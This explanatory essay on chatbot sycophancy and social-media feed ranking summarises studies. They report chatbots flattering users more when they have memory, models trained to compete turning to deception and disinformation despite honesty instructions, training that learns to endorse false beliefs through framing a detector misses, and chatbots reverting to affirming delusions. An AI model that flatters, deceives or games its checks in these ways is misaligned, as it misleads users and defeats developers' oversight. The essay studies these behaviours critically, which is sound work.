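Many chatbots now store facts about their users and use them in later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this memory makes chatbots more agreeable. For two weeks, 38 American students brought their everyday questions to a chatbot set up for the study, sending an average of 90 messages each. A language model then summarised each student's conversations in a short personality profile.

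The researchers next gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?". An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong. The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with the profile.

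| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with full history (percentage points) | Change with profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate therefore went from 30% to roughly 75%. How well the model understood the student's personality made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, the only two models for which the researchers checked this. Some models also became more agreeable when the researchers gave them conversations unrelated to any student. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in the profile. If so, a developer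 could keep the memory and change the instruction.

The study had few participants, all of them students, and it used a simple form of memory that the researchers built because they could not test the companies' own. GPT 5.1's results show that a model can have a profile of the user without becoming significantly more sycophantic. But if memory does make a model more sycophantic, a developer who tests only fresh conversations would miss the increase. It would affect returning users, whose ratings and visits help shape the next version. If those users reward the extra agreement, training can strengthen it further.

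### Competition between providers

Making a chatbot less agreeable can be technically easy. Lee describes simulated conversations with eight models in which telling the models not to reinforce users' beliefs just to please them cut replies affirming delusions by 73.8%. But the people in Hall and Hart's experiment were less fond of the chatbot that challenged them, so a company that makes such a change may lose customers to a rival.

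Suppose two companies have 100 users each, and each can make its chatbot either candid or flattering. If only one of them flatters, 20 users move to it.

| | Company B is candid | Company B flatters |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is candid | A 100, B 100 | A 80, B 120 |
| Company A flatters | A 120, B 80 | A 100, B 100 |

A gets 20 more users by flattering, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both flatter, neither gains any users and all 200 get worse advice. Either company might prefer that neither flatter (the top left cell), but it can't bring that about alone. OpenAI's reported decision in December 2025 to make more use of signals from users, after a challenge from Google, fits this pattern.

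*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this kind of competition with language models that learned to win over customers, voters or social media users.

| Setting | Competitive gain | What increased with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and encouragement of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

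The models behaved this way even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. An increase of 188.6% means nearly three times as much disinformation, though this could still be a small share of posts if disinformation was rare to begin with. The audiences were simulated, and the models were competing to write persuasive messages, whereas companies compete for subscribers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for competitive success can override an instruction to be honest, but only indirect evidence about the chatbot market.

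Competition can also work against flattery. A firm that pays for a chatbot to check contracts loses money if the chatbot approves bad ones. Among people who tried all three of Ibrahim and colleagues' versions, 45% preferred the neutral or the challenging one. If candour attracted 20 users in the example above, both companies would have a reason to be candid. Whether competition favours flattery depends on how many users a company would lose by becoming more candid, which outsiders rarely know.

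### Habits that outlast their reward

A company that wants to remove a habit may find that it has spread beyond the context where training rewarded it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces one such case. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used metaphors about goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025.

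The source was an optional personality called "Nerdy". OpenAI had trained its models with a reward for playing this character well, and the reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" scored higher than other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

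OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had been told to be Nerdy. But as goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. The absolute increase there was much smaller, because the starting rate was low. OpenAI describes how such a habit can then grow:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the playful answers contain goblins.
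2. The model therefore produces more answers with goblins.
3. Engineers reuse some of the model's answers as examples in later training.
4. A model that learns from these examples becomes more likely to mention goblins, even if the original reward has gone.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress these mentions.

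Goblins are harmless, and OpenAI acknowledges that some people find them delightful. The reward was also for a style that users had selected, not for their approval. The case is therefore evidence about how habits spread, but it provides little evidence about flattery itself. Goblins are unusually easy to trace because engineers can search for the word. Flattery could also spread through reused answers, but it would be much harder to find because engineers can't search for undeserved agreement in the same way. Meta's companion characters may have passed on their emoji similarly.

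### Whether users who choose the behaviour reject it

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, protests under the slogan #Keep4o brought it back for paying customers within about 24 hours, according to Lambert's *Lecture 13*. In February 2026 OpenAI moved to retire it permanently, and the protests made national news. People don't usually campaign to keep something they reject, so these protests seriously challenge the claim that GPT-4o's behaviour was unendorsed.

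The protesters were also better informed than the people in OpenAI's A/B test. By August 2025 the model's flattery had been in the news for months, and many of the protesters had talked with it for a long time. They may have wanted something different from what researchers think a chatbot should provide. Lee points out that not every conversation is for learning, and that a chatbot which starts by contradicting someone who needs comfort can be accurate but cruel. Ibrahim and colleagues also did not find that people were emotionally worse off after three weeks with the sycophantic version than with the neutral or challenging one. On this view, critics who override such choices substitute their own preferences for the users'.

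The reasons people give for choosing a sycophantic chatbot make their choice weaker evidence that they endorse its behaviour. In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, those who picked the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They had exchanged only three messages with each version and had not seen the results of its advice. The shopping experiment showed that people can be happy with a chatbot until they learn the outcome.

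Some of the harms are also hard for users to notice. Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of this to people comparing the chatbot with their friends and family, because it made them feel almost as understood. In a separate study, people who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand it. Users who are less satisfied with their social lives might blame their friends rather than the chatbot.

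PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which sycophantic chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that disagreed with people had the opposite effect. The third experiment had 1,183 participants.

These costs look fairly small, and not every study finds them. The difference in social satisfaction was about a fifth of a point, even though Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. Their participants did not come to see themselves as further above average, and in an additional study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not lead participants to put more blame on the other person in a conflict. One possible reason the results conflict is that some studies compare the sycophantic chatbot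 with a neutral one, which isolates the effect of agreement, while others compare it with a disagreeable one, which adds an effect of its own.

A small average effect can hide serious effects on some people. Lee cites a South Korean survey of 1,019 recent users of generative AI, 449 of whom had used it for mental health or counselling. About 80 of those 449 (17.8%) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The figures Lee gives don't show how often the chatbot had merely agreed with them, or how many regretted the decision.

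Sam Altman said that the protesters' attachment to GPT-4o feels "different and stronger" than people's attachment to earlier kinds of technology. Critics can take this as a sign of dependence, but people also protest when they lose a doctor they trust. Using the model may have created a user's taste for it, as with the man whose feed gave him a taste for political rants. If so, asking the most devoted users what they want would be a poor way to tell dependence from trust.

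Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose between styles is unlikely to be enough, because most will choose the sycophantic one. They assume that this choice is a mistake, which is the point in dispute. Someone who knowingly asks for nothing but praise has endorsed it, so the dispute is mainly about people who got flattery by default or who chose it believing it was honest.

Researchers can learn more by varying what people know when they judge an answer. A team from Bocconi University, Stanford and Sciences Po has registered an experiment that does this, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*. Participants answer 40 multiple-choice questions and see and rate an AI's response to 30 of them. The researchers vary when participants learn the correct answers. If people still give high ratings to a response that they know was wrong but agreed with them, they would seem to value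 agreement for its own sake. If the ratings fall, the earlier approval depended on not knowing the response was wrong. But a quiz about mathematics or English usage can't show what people want when they are lonely or upset.

To test whether users endorse a chatbot that agrees with them, a company could separate agreement from warmth, which GPT-4o combined. It could randomly assign users to one of two equally warm chatbots, one agreeable and one candid, for several months. It would then show everyone how the two chatbots had answered the same requests and what had happened to the people who took the advice, and let them choose one for the following months. If most people in both groups chose the agreeable chatbot, critics would have to accept that these users endorse it. If most chose the candid one, the protests over GPT-4o would look more like a defence of its warmth than of its flattery.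 If each group preferred the chatbot it already had, that would suggest that using a chatbot shapes what people want from it.

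## Ranking feeds by what users say they value

Several methods rank posts automatically by something closer than clicks to what users would endorse, and some platforms already use them in part. According to *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness, and Interest* (2024), YouTube has long used survey answers to keep its recommendations in line with viewers' satisfaction. X and Polis, an online tool for public deliberation, have promoted content that wins support from people who used to disagree, with varying success.

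### Asking a few users and predicting the rest

The most direct method is to ask a small share of users about a post they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time. The platform can't ask about every post, so it trains a model on the answers, much as chatbot makers train a reward model on ratings. The model estimates how likely a given user is to answer yes for a given post, and the ranking formula includes this estimate as another weighted term.

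In the earlier invented example, a jab at a rival political camp scored 0.24 and a pleasant photograph 0.11, because replies had a high weight. Suppose the new model predicts that 60% of similar users would call the photograph worth their time, but only 20% would say the same of the jab. If the survey estimate has a weight of 0.5, the photograph scores 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.41 and the jab scores 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.34. At any weight below about 0.33, the jab would still come first, so a platform can run surveys and use the answers without changing its feed much.

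Most people ignore such questions, and those who answer may be unusual. If 2% of satisfied viewers respond but only 1% of dissatisfied ones, a post that satisfies half its viewers will appear to satisfy two thirds of them. This can change the order of posts if the difference in response rates varies between them. It probably does, since someone annoyed by a political post may be keener to answer than someone bored by a gardening video.

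### Calibrating clicks with a rare complaint

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) use feedback that users volunteer. Twitter's notifications recommending tweets had a "See less often" button. Even a few presses are useful, because their meaning is fairly clear. The researchers assume that nobody presses the button on a notification they value, and use these presses as an "anchor" to estimate how strongly clicks, replies and other common actions indicate that a user values a notification.

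Suppose that when people open a notification they don't want, 1 in 100 presses the button. Each press then stands for about 100 unwanted notifications, and on 99 of those the user did nothing. The share of unwanted notifications after any action is

share unwanted = (presses ÷ notifications with that action) ÷ (press rate on unwanted notifications)

| What the user did | Notifications | Presses | Estimated unwanted | Estimated chance that the user valued it |
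|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 100,000 | 350 | 35,000 | 65% |
| Clicked and retweeted | 10,000 | 5 | 500 | 95% |

A few hundred presses are therefore enough to show that a click is much weaker evidence of value than a retweet. The numbers in the table are invented, but Milli and colleagues fitted a fuller version of this model to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. They estimated the chance that a user valued a notification at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply.

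Users often open a notification before deciding that they don't want it, so presses are more common after clicks. An early version of the model did not account for this and gave a clicked notification only a 32% chance of being valued, below the 50% it assumed for notifications in general. It treated clicks as evidence of dislike, when people were clicking to find out what the notification contained.

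The percentages also depend on assumptions that nobody can check directly. To estimate how people behave when they don't value a notification, the researchers assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by the algorithm had some. The order of the actions is therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures. Some users may also break the rule about the button, like the music listeners who avoided songs they liked to keep from hearing too many of them.

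A more serious limit is that the anchor defines what "value" means. Someone who enjoys a quarrel and regrets it the next day won't press "See less often", so the quarrel counts as valued. The high figure for replies fits poorly with Epstein and colleagues' finding that people on X often reply to posts that don't match their values, though notifications differ from the main feed. To detect regret, a platform would need a different anchor, such as a button for posts that users wish they had skipped.

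Milli and colleagues deliberately reported no engagement results, because a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by engagement. They suggest checking the measure against surveys instead, and revising it if more users complain or leave.

### Using return visits to separate impulse from value

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app and the impulsive self prolongs the session. Return visits should therefore reveal more about what people want than viewing time does. One way to use them is to assume that impulsive content's effect on return visits fades quickly, while useful content has a weaker but longer-lasting effect.

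Suppose an evening of clickbait leads to one extra visit the next day, and this effect halves each day after that. An evening of useful posts leads to only 0.2 extra visits the next day, but this effect shrinks by 5% a day. Clickbait brings five times as many extra visits the next day, but over the following months it brings 2 in total, compared with 4 for the useful posts. A statistical model can estimate both effects from the times at which people return, and the platform can then rank posts by the lasting effect.

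The weak point is that a compulsion can also last for months. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

Zou and colleagues studied clicks that people come to regret. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, nearly everyone reported sometimes hesitating over a recommendation. Some also continued with content after realising that they didn't want it, which the researchers call "tolerance". Signs of it include clicking on a product without buying it or watching only a little of a video. Most systems record these clicks as successes.

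The researchers ran live tests on a video platform with millions of users, in which the system distinguished impulsive clicks from real interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The gain is small, but it shows that a platform can discount some of its engagement data and keep more users. It is weaker evidence that those users were better off, because impulsive effects should still be strong a day after a visit.

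### Approval from both sides

Cross-divide ranking, often called bridging, promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, and 45% of each party approve of another. If the parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 45%. A ranking that scores each post by its approval in the less favourable party would put the second post first, 45% against 10%.

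Surveys and anchors are meant to identify what a particular user values, whereas bridging serves a social goal that the user may not share. In Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit, a simulated feed based on people's own choices contained fewer posts from the side they opposed. A feed that brings political opponents together may therefore be good for a country without being what its users asked for.

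### Removing hostile posts from X

Researchers outside the platforms can test such rankings with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the user sees it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A later version appeared in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

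A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of people's feeds. After three days without changes, some participants had these posts moved far down their feeds for a week, while others had more of them added. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

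| Change compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party (0 to 100), after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. They found no significant difference in people's emotions afterwards, so the effects on anger and sadness were probably brief. They surveyed warmth only on the day after the experiment ended, so it is unclear how long that change lasted.

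The 2024 version reports no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, though the differences went in the expected direction. The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts. Both accounts suggest that removing most of the hostility reduces engagement only a little.

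Nobody asked the participants whether they wanted the hostile posts removed, and 74% said the extension had not affected their experience. The experiment therefore shows that a different ranking can change how people feel about their opponents, but not that they would have chosen it.

### Five rankings over six months

A much longer test began a few weeks later, in September 2024, and ran until February 2025. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) held a competition for alternative rankings, picked three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to one of the five rankings or to an unchanged feed. The extension worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. The table gives the effects on polarisation in standard deviations, using an index of how people felt about each party and about having friends in it.

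| Ranking | What it did | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
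| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes and found significant effects on only three, so one of these could be a fluke. But all five rankings reduced polarisation, and the overall effect is similar in size to that in the shorter experiment on X.

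The cross-divide ranking, Diverse Approval, did not do especially well. It had no significant effect on polarisation and was the only ranking that seemed to reduce time on X. This is not a decisive test of ranking by cross-divide approval, because a language model's estimate of what average Democrats and Republicans would value may be a poor substitute for their real approval.

On average, people in the treated groups spent only about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook, 12 seconds less on Reddit and 19 seconds more on X. That outsiders with a browser extension could increase viewing time on X suggests that its own ranking had not maximised it. X, at least, could apparently have made its feed less divisive and increased use at the same time.

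But the new feeds made users' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News, which had one of the largest effects on polarisation, caused the largest drop (0.068), followed by Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones caused no significant decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that posts that contradict people's expectations can be unpleasant, and that the added posts may have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

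The survey results also come from only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants, because the rest did not complete the last survey, even though the researchers had recruited them through survey and market research companies. People who dropped out did not differ detectably between the groups, so the comparison is probably fair, but a platform that relied on volunteers' answers would continually have to deal with missing answers.

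### Young adults who curated a news feed

People can also describe the whole feed they want instead of judging single posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react instinctively. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but had not engaged more with such posts while scrolling.

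Of the 38 people who took this test, 34 engaged with low-quality content and then gave that kind of content no more than one coin. The test was likely to produce a gap between what people engaged with and what they gave coins to, because they reacted in a hurry but could take their time over the coins. Kim and colleagues left out the other four because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap, so their interviews can't show how common it is.

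In the interviews, 20 participants each picked a fictional user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and designed a feed for that user by naming the values it should serve and arranging posts from a set of 15. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. These feeds were less similar to a feed ranked by total engagement than randomly ordered feeds were, and participants described them as more satisfying. One participant said the engagement-based feed was "more about shock value and entertainment".

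The curated feeds also mixed political views about as much as the engagement-based one, unlike the simulated feed from the Twitter audit. The task may explain the difference. People who design a feed for someone else while an interviewer asks about values are likely to describe what a person ought to read, and these participants did not have to use the feed when tired after work. They also compared their own work with a crude ranking that ignored the fictional user's interests, so their satisfaction is weak evidence of how much they would like such a feed in daily life.

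### Interviewing people about the feed they want

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people design their own feeds. They argue that people struggle to describe what they want until they face specific choices. All 400 participants first wrote a short description of a feed. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities that made a post good or bad. For instance, someone who wanted news about "my community" got a question about which area that meant. The other half wrote a second description using a list of things to consider.

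Another language model used each description to filter and rank posts from Bluesky. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds. The order varied so that it would not reveal which feed was which.

| | After the interview | After the written instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

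The interview also raised the share of posts that people liked from 50% to 56% and cut the share they disliked from 28% to 22%. Written advice made no significant difference. People who had been interviewed rated the posts from their first description lower than the other group did. Popowski and colleagues think that the interview made them more exacting.

Still, more than a quarter preferred the feed from their own brief description. Many of them found the new feed repetitive, and some had expressed so many preferences that few posts met them all. One *Star Wars* fan got more posts about *Star Wars* from the brief description because the extra requirements had diluted the main one. An accurate record of what someone says they want can therefore produce a worse feed than a vague one, especially when no posts match it.

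The study compared two kinds of stated preference and included no engagement-based feed. It shows that a careful interview captures people's wishes better than a text box, but not that the resulting feed would be better than what X or Facebook already shows them. Participants also judged the feeds minutes after describing them, before boredom or a change of mood could affect their opinion.

Newer tools let people correct a feed as they use it. *Compass* (2026) tests a system in which users can attach example posts to their preferences and get updates on them while scrolling. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes work by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people re-rank their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Both approaches require more effort from users than an ordinary feed does, and the people who most need the controls may be least inclined to use them.

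### Does use recover?

Moving away from engagement-based ranking usually reduces use at first. The Meta experiment and the one by Gauthier and colleagues found signs of this with chronological feeds. But a chronological feed ignores both what users value and what they click on, so these results probably overstate how much a well-designed alternative would reduce use.

Three results give reason to expect some recovery. The patient platform in Besbes and colleagues' model lost almost no engagement, and Chai kept more customers by avoiding disliked replies than by prolonging conversations. The third result, from Zou and colleagues, covers only the next day.

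The six-month experiment is the best evidence on longer periods, and it does not show a full recovery in use on every platform. Stray and colleagues suspect they measured lasting effects, citing industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. If they are right, use of Facebook and Reddit settled slightly below its old level and use of X slightly above. However, the extension could not change feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place.

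The experiment also couldn't show how politicians and publishers would adapt if a platform changed the ranking for everyone. A company could learn more by moving whole regions to a new ranking, but it would need to wait well beyond the three months users take to adjust. Seven-day tests like those Meta used for its AI characters would mostly measure the initial loss.

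## Correcting the reward and testing chatbots before release

Surveys can improve a feed by adding judgements that clicks leave out. Chatbot developers already train on people's judgements, and part of their problem is that training amplifies raters' slight preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the ratings but correcting the reward that developers derive from them.

### A penalty on agreement

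Their target is modest: training should not make the chatbot endorse users' false beliefs more often than the base policy did. Many policies would meet it, including a useless one that answers nothing. Shapira and colleagues therefore look for the policy that meets the target while staying as close as possible to the result of ordinary training, so that the chatbot keeps the rest of what it learned from raters. They prove that there is exactly one. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

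penalty = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers ÷ average weight of correcting answers)

As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and an answer's weight is e^(β × score). If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero, because training would reduce agreement even without a penalty.

In the earlier example, the base policy agreed with a false belief 30% of the time, and each agreeing answer scored 0.5 while each correction scored 0. At a pressure of 4, the average weight is 7.39 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and dividing that by the pressure gives a penalty of 0.5, which cancels the gap in scores. Agreement therefore stays at 30% instead of rising to 76%.

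The penalty does nothing about the original 30%, which may be most of the problem in some models, such as the small open ones that Yang and colleagues tested.

When scores vary within each group, the average gap can be the wrong penalty to subtract. In another earlier example, agreeing answers scored 1, most corrections scored 0 and a few excellent ones scored 3, which made the average gap 0.85. The formula gives a penalty of only 0.33 at a pressure of 1 and none at a pressure of 2, because the excellent corrections already limit how often the chatbot agrees.

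Working out a separate penalty for every question would take too many resources, and the results might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all questions. This stops agreement from rising on average, though it can still rise on some questions. Suppose that, at a pressure of 2, agreeing answers score 1 point higher on half the questions and no higher on the rest. A shared penalty of about 0.6 keeps the average agreement rate at 30%, but the chatbot then agrees 49% of the time on the first half and 11% on the second.

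Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, so it is unclear how much more useful a chatbot would remain under it than under a cruder penalty.

### Why agreement is hard to detect

To apply the penalty, a developer must know whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer endorses it. The first is easy to check for quiz questions, which have an answer key, but not for questions such as whether to leave a partner. If the penalty also fell on agreement with true beliefs, the chatbot would learn to contradict people who are right. Suppose the base policy agrees with correct users 90% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement and disagreement equally. At a pressure of 4, a penalty of 0.5 on all agreement would cut this to 55%.

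A developer could detect endorsement with a language model as a judge, a small classifier, or a probe that estimates agreement from a model's internal activity. Shapira and colleagues cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. But users often only imply what they believe, and an answer can support a belief through what it emphasises, so a detector will make mistakes that the model can learn to exploit during training.

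Suppose that 25% of the answers in the example endorse the false belief outright and 5% endorse it through framing, which together make up the 30% that agree. Both kinds score 0.5, but the detector recognises only outright endorsement, so the penalty of 0.5 applies only to the 25%.

| Kind of answer | Before optimisation | Pressure 4 | Pressure 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright endorsement | 25% | 19% | 7% |
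| Endorsement through framing | 5% | 28% | 74% |
| Correction | 70% | 53% | 19% |

Endorsement has actually risen from 30% to 81%, although the detector shows a fall from 25% to 7%. A developer could notice this by having people check a sample, or by using a second detector not used in training. Meta found a warning sign in a similar way, by comparing its reward model's scores on two sources of chats.

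Framing can mislead even when every statement is true. Suppose someone thinks a theory is as likely to be true as false, and that three pieces of evidence support it and seven equally strong pieces oppose it. If each piece doubles or halves the odds, all ten together make the theory 16 times as likely to be false as true. A chatbot that mentions only the three supporting pieces makes the theory look 8 times as likely to be true as false.

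*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly but don't realise that the chatbot is sycophantic. Across 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, higher levels led more users to become confident of something false. According to The Decoder, this happened to some users even when the chatbot could make only true statements, so a detector that looked for false statements would not have flagged those replies.

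### Getting judgements from elsewhere

Developers could instead have someone other than the user rate the answers. This should help if users tend to reward answers that share their own mistakes, though the evidence for that is only indirect. But an outsider knows less about the user's circumstances, so advice that seems balanced to them may be wrong for someone with a violent partner. Outside raters can also share the user's misconception if it is a common one.

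A second option is to have a language model judge answers against written rules. Anthropic did something like this after studying a million conversations with Claude, according to *Anthropic Reduces Claude's Flattery in Relationship Advice* (2026). People asked for personal advice in about 6% of the conversations, and 12% of those, or roughly 7,200, concerned relationships. Claude sometimes accepted one side of a story uncritically or mistook friendliness for romantic interest. Anthropic retrained it on conversations targeting these patterns and evaluated its answers against Claude's constitution. When people wanted relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered them half as often as Opus 4.6 did.

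That is a large improvement in a real product, though the same company wrote the rules, trained the model and measured the result. If the judge and the chatbot have the same blind spot, neither training nor testing will expose it. Written rules also don't guarantee an unbiased reward, as the reward model trained on Gemma's judgements showed. They also replace the raters' idea of good advice with the developer's, which users may not share either.

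For some tasks a program can check the answer, as unit tests do for code and proof checkers do for mathematics. If such a check rewarded a chatbot for agreeing with the user, that would be a fault engineers could correct. But people seek reassurance mostly about things that no program can check.

A third option is to collect ratings after users have seen the consequences. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, training on such ratings greatly reduced regret, but the shoppers were simulated and their outcomes were available at once. With real people, a company might wait months to learn whether a career change worked out, and many users would never report back.

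Outcomes also depend on luck. If frank advice turns out well 70% of the time and flattering advice 60%, a developer needs to know the outcomes of about 350 pieces of each kind of advice to detect the difference reliably. Some harms never show up in hindsight, because users see only the results of what they chose to do. A man whose chatbot assures him that his brother is to blame for their quarrel may never find out that an apology would have ended it.

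### Telling a finished model to be frank

Giving a model an instruction takes far fewer resources than retraining it, and in the simulated conversations that Lee describes, an instruction prevented most of the replies affirming delusions. Researchers have tried many wordings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares two. The milder one asks the model to consider whether a claim is correct and "gently point that out" if it isn't, and the firmer one includes the line "Do not change your answer merely because the user pushes back."

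A short instruction can reduce sycophancy more than a long one. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested eight variants of Google's Gemini models with two kinds of instruction. One banned flattery and agreement with false or baseless claims. The other set out an elaborate procedure for reasoning about the request. The simple instruction worked better in seven of the eight variants, with an average sycophancy score of 1.16, compared with 1.42 for the procedure. It cut the severity of ego-boosting replies, the worst category, by 60.9%. The proposed explanation is that a long procedure gives the model room to rationalise agreement, which is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it.

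An instruction against sycophancy can also make a model vague. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) tested such an instruction on Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek, using factual questions accompanied by a user's wrong belief. The instruction reduced switches from a correct answer to the user's wrong one by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when the models answered without a reasoning stage, it also turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into expressions of uncertainty. With reasoning, this happened less often, but the instruction turned about a fifth of Qwen's and Doubao's previously uncertain answers into wrong ones.

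The effect of correcting a chatbot may soon wear off in a long conversation. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) tested three interventions on chatbots that were affirming a simulated user's delusions: telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and having it assess its own behaviour. Each led the models to disagree openly, but they went back to affirming the delusions within a few turns of the user returning to the subject.

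The models knew enough to criticise the claims, because they did so correctly when Luthra presented them separately. He suspects that a model imitates its own earlier replies, so one correction can't outweigh many affirmations. He has not tested this, and most of his experiments used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If he is right, an instruction would work best if it were present from the first message, and an honest answer at the start of a conversation would reveal little about whether the fiftieth reply would be honest.

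### How tests measure sycophancy

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release. The basic test asks the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion included. If the model answers the neutral version correctly but repeats the user's mistake in the other, the opinion probably changed its answer. The neutral version distinguishes sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know the answer will often get both wrong.

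*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) uses Syco-Bench, a set of tests that measure, among other things, whether a model favours an idea because it is the user's and how readily it goes along with delusional statements.

Results depend heavily on what counts as sycophantic. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) evaluates answers to 437 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of common misconceptions. An answer fails if it agrees with the false claim, calls a clear matter "nuanced", makes the claim seem more credible by raising irrelevant exceptions, or opens with so much affirmation that a user seeking confirmation would feel validated. A test that checked only for the correct fact would pass many of the answers that fail here. The criterion about affirmation is debatable, because a warm opening may get an upset person to read the correction.

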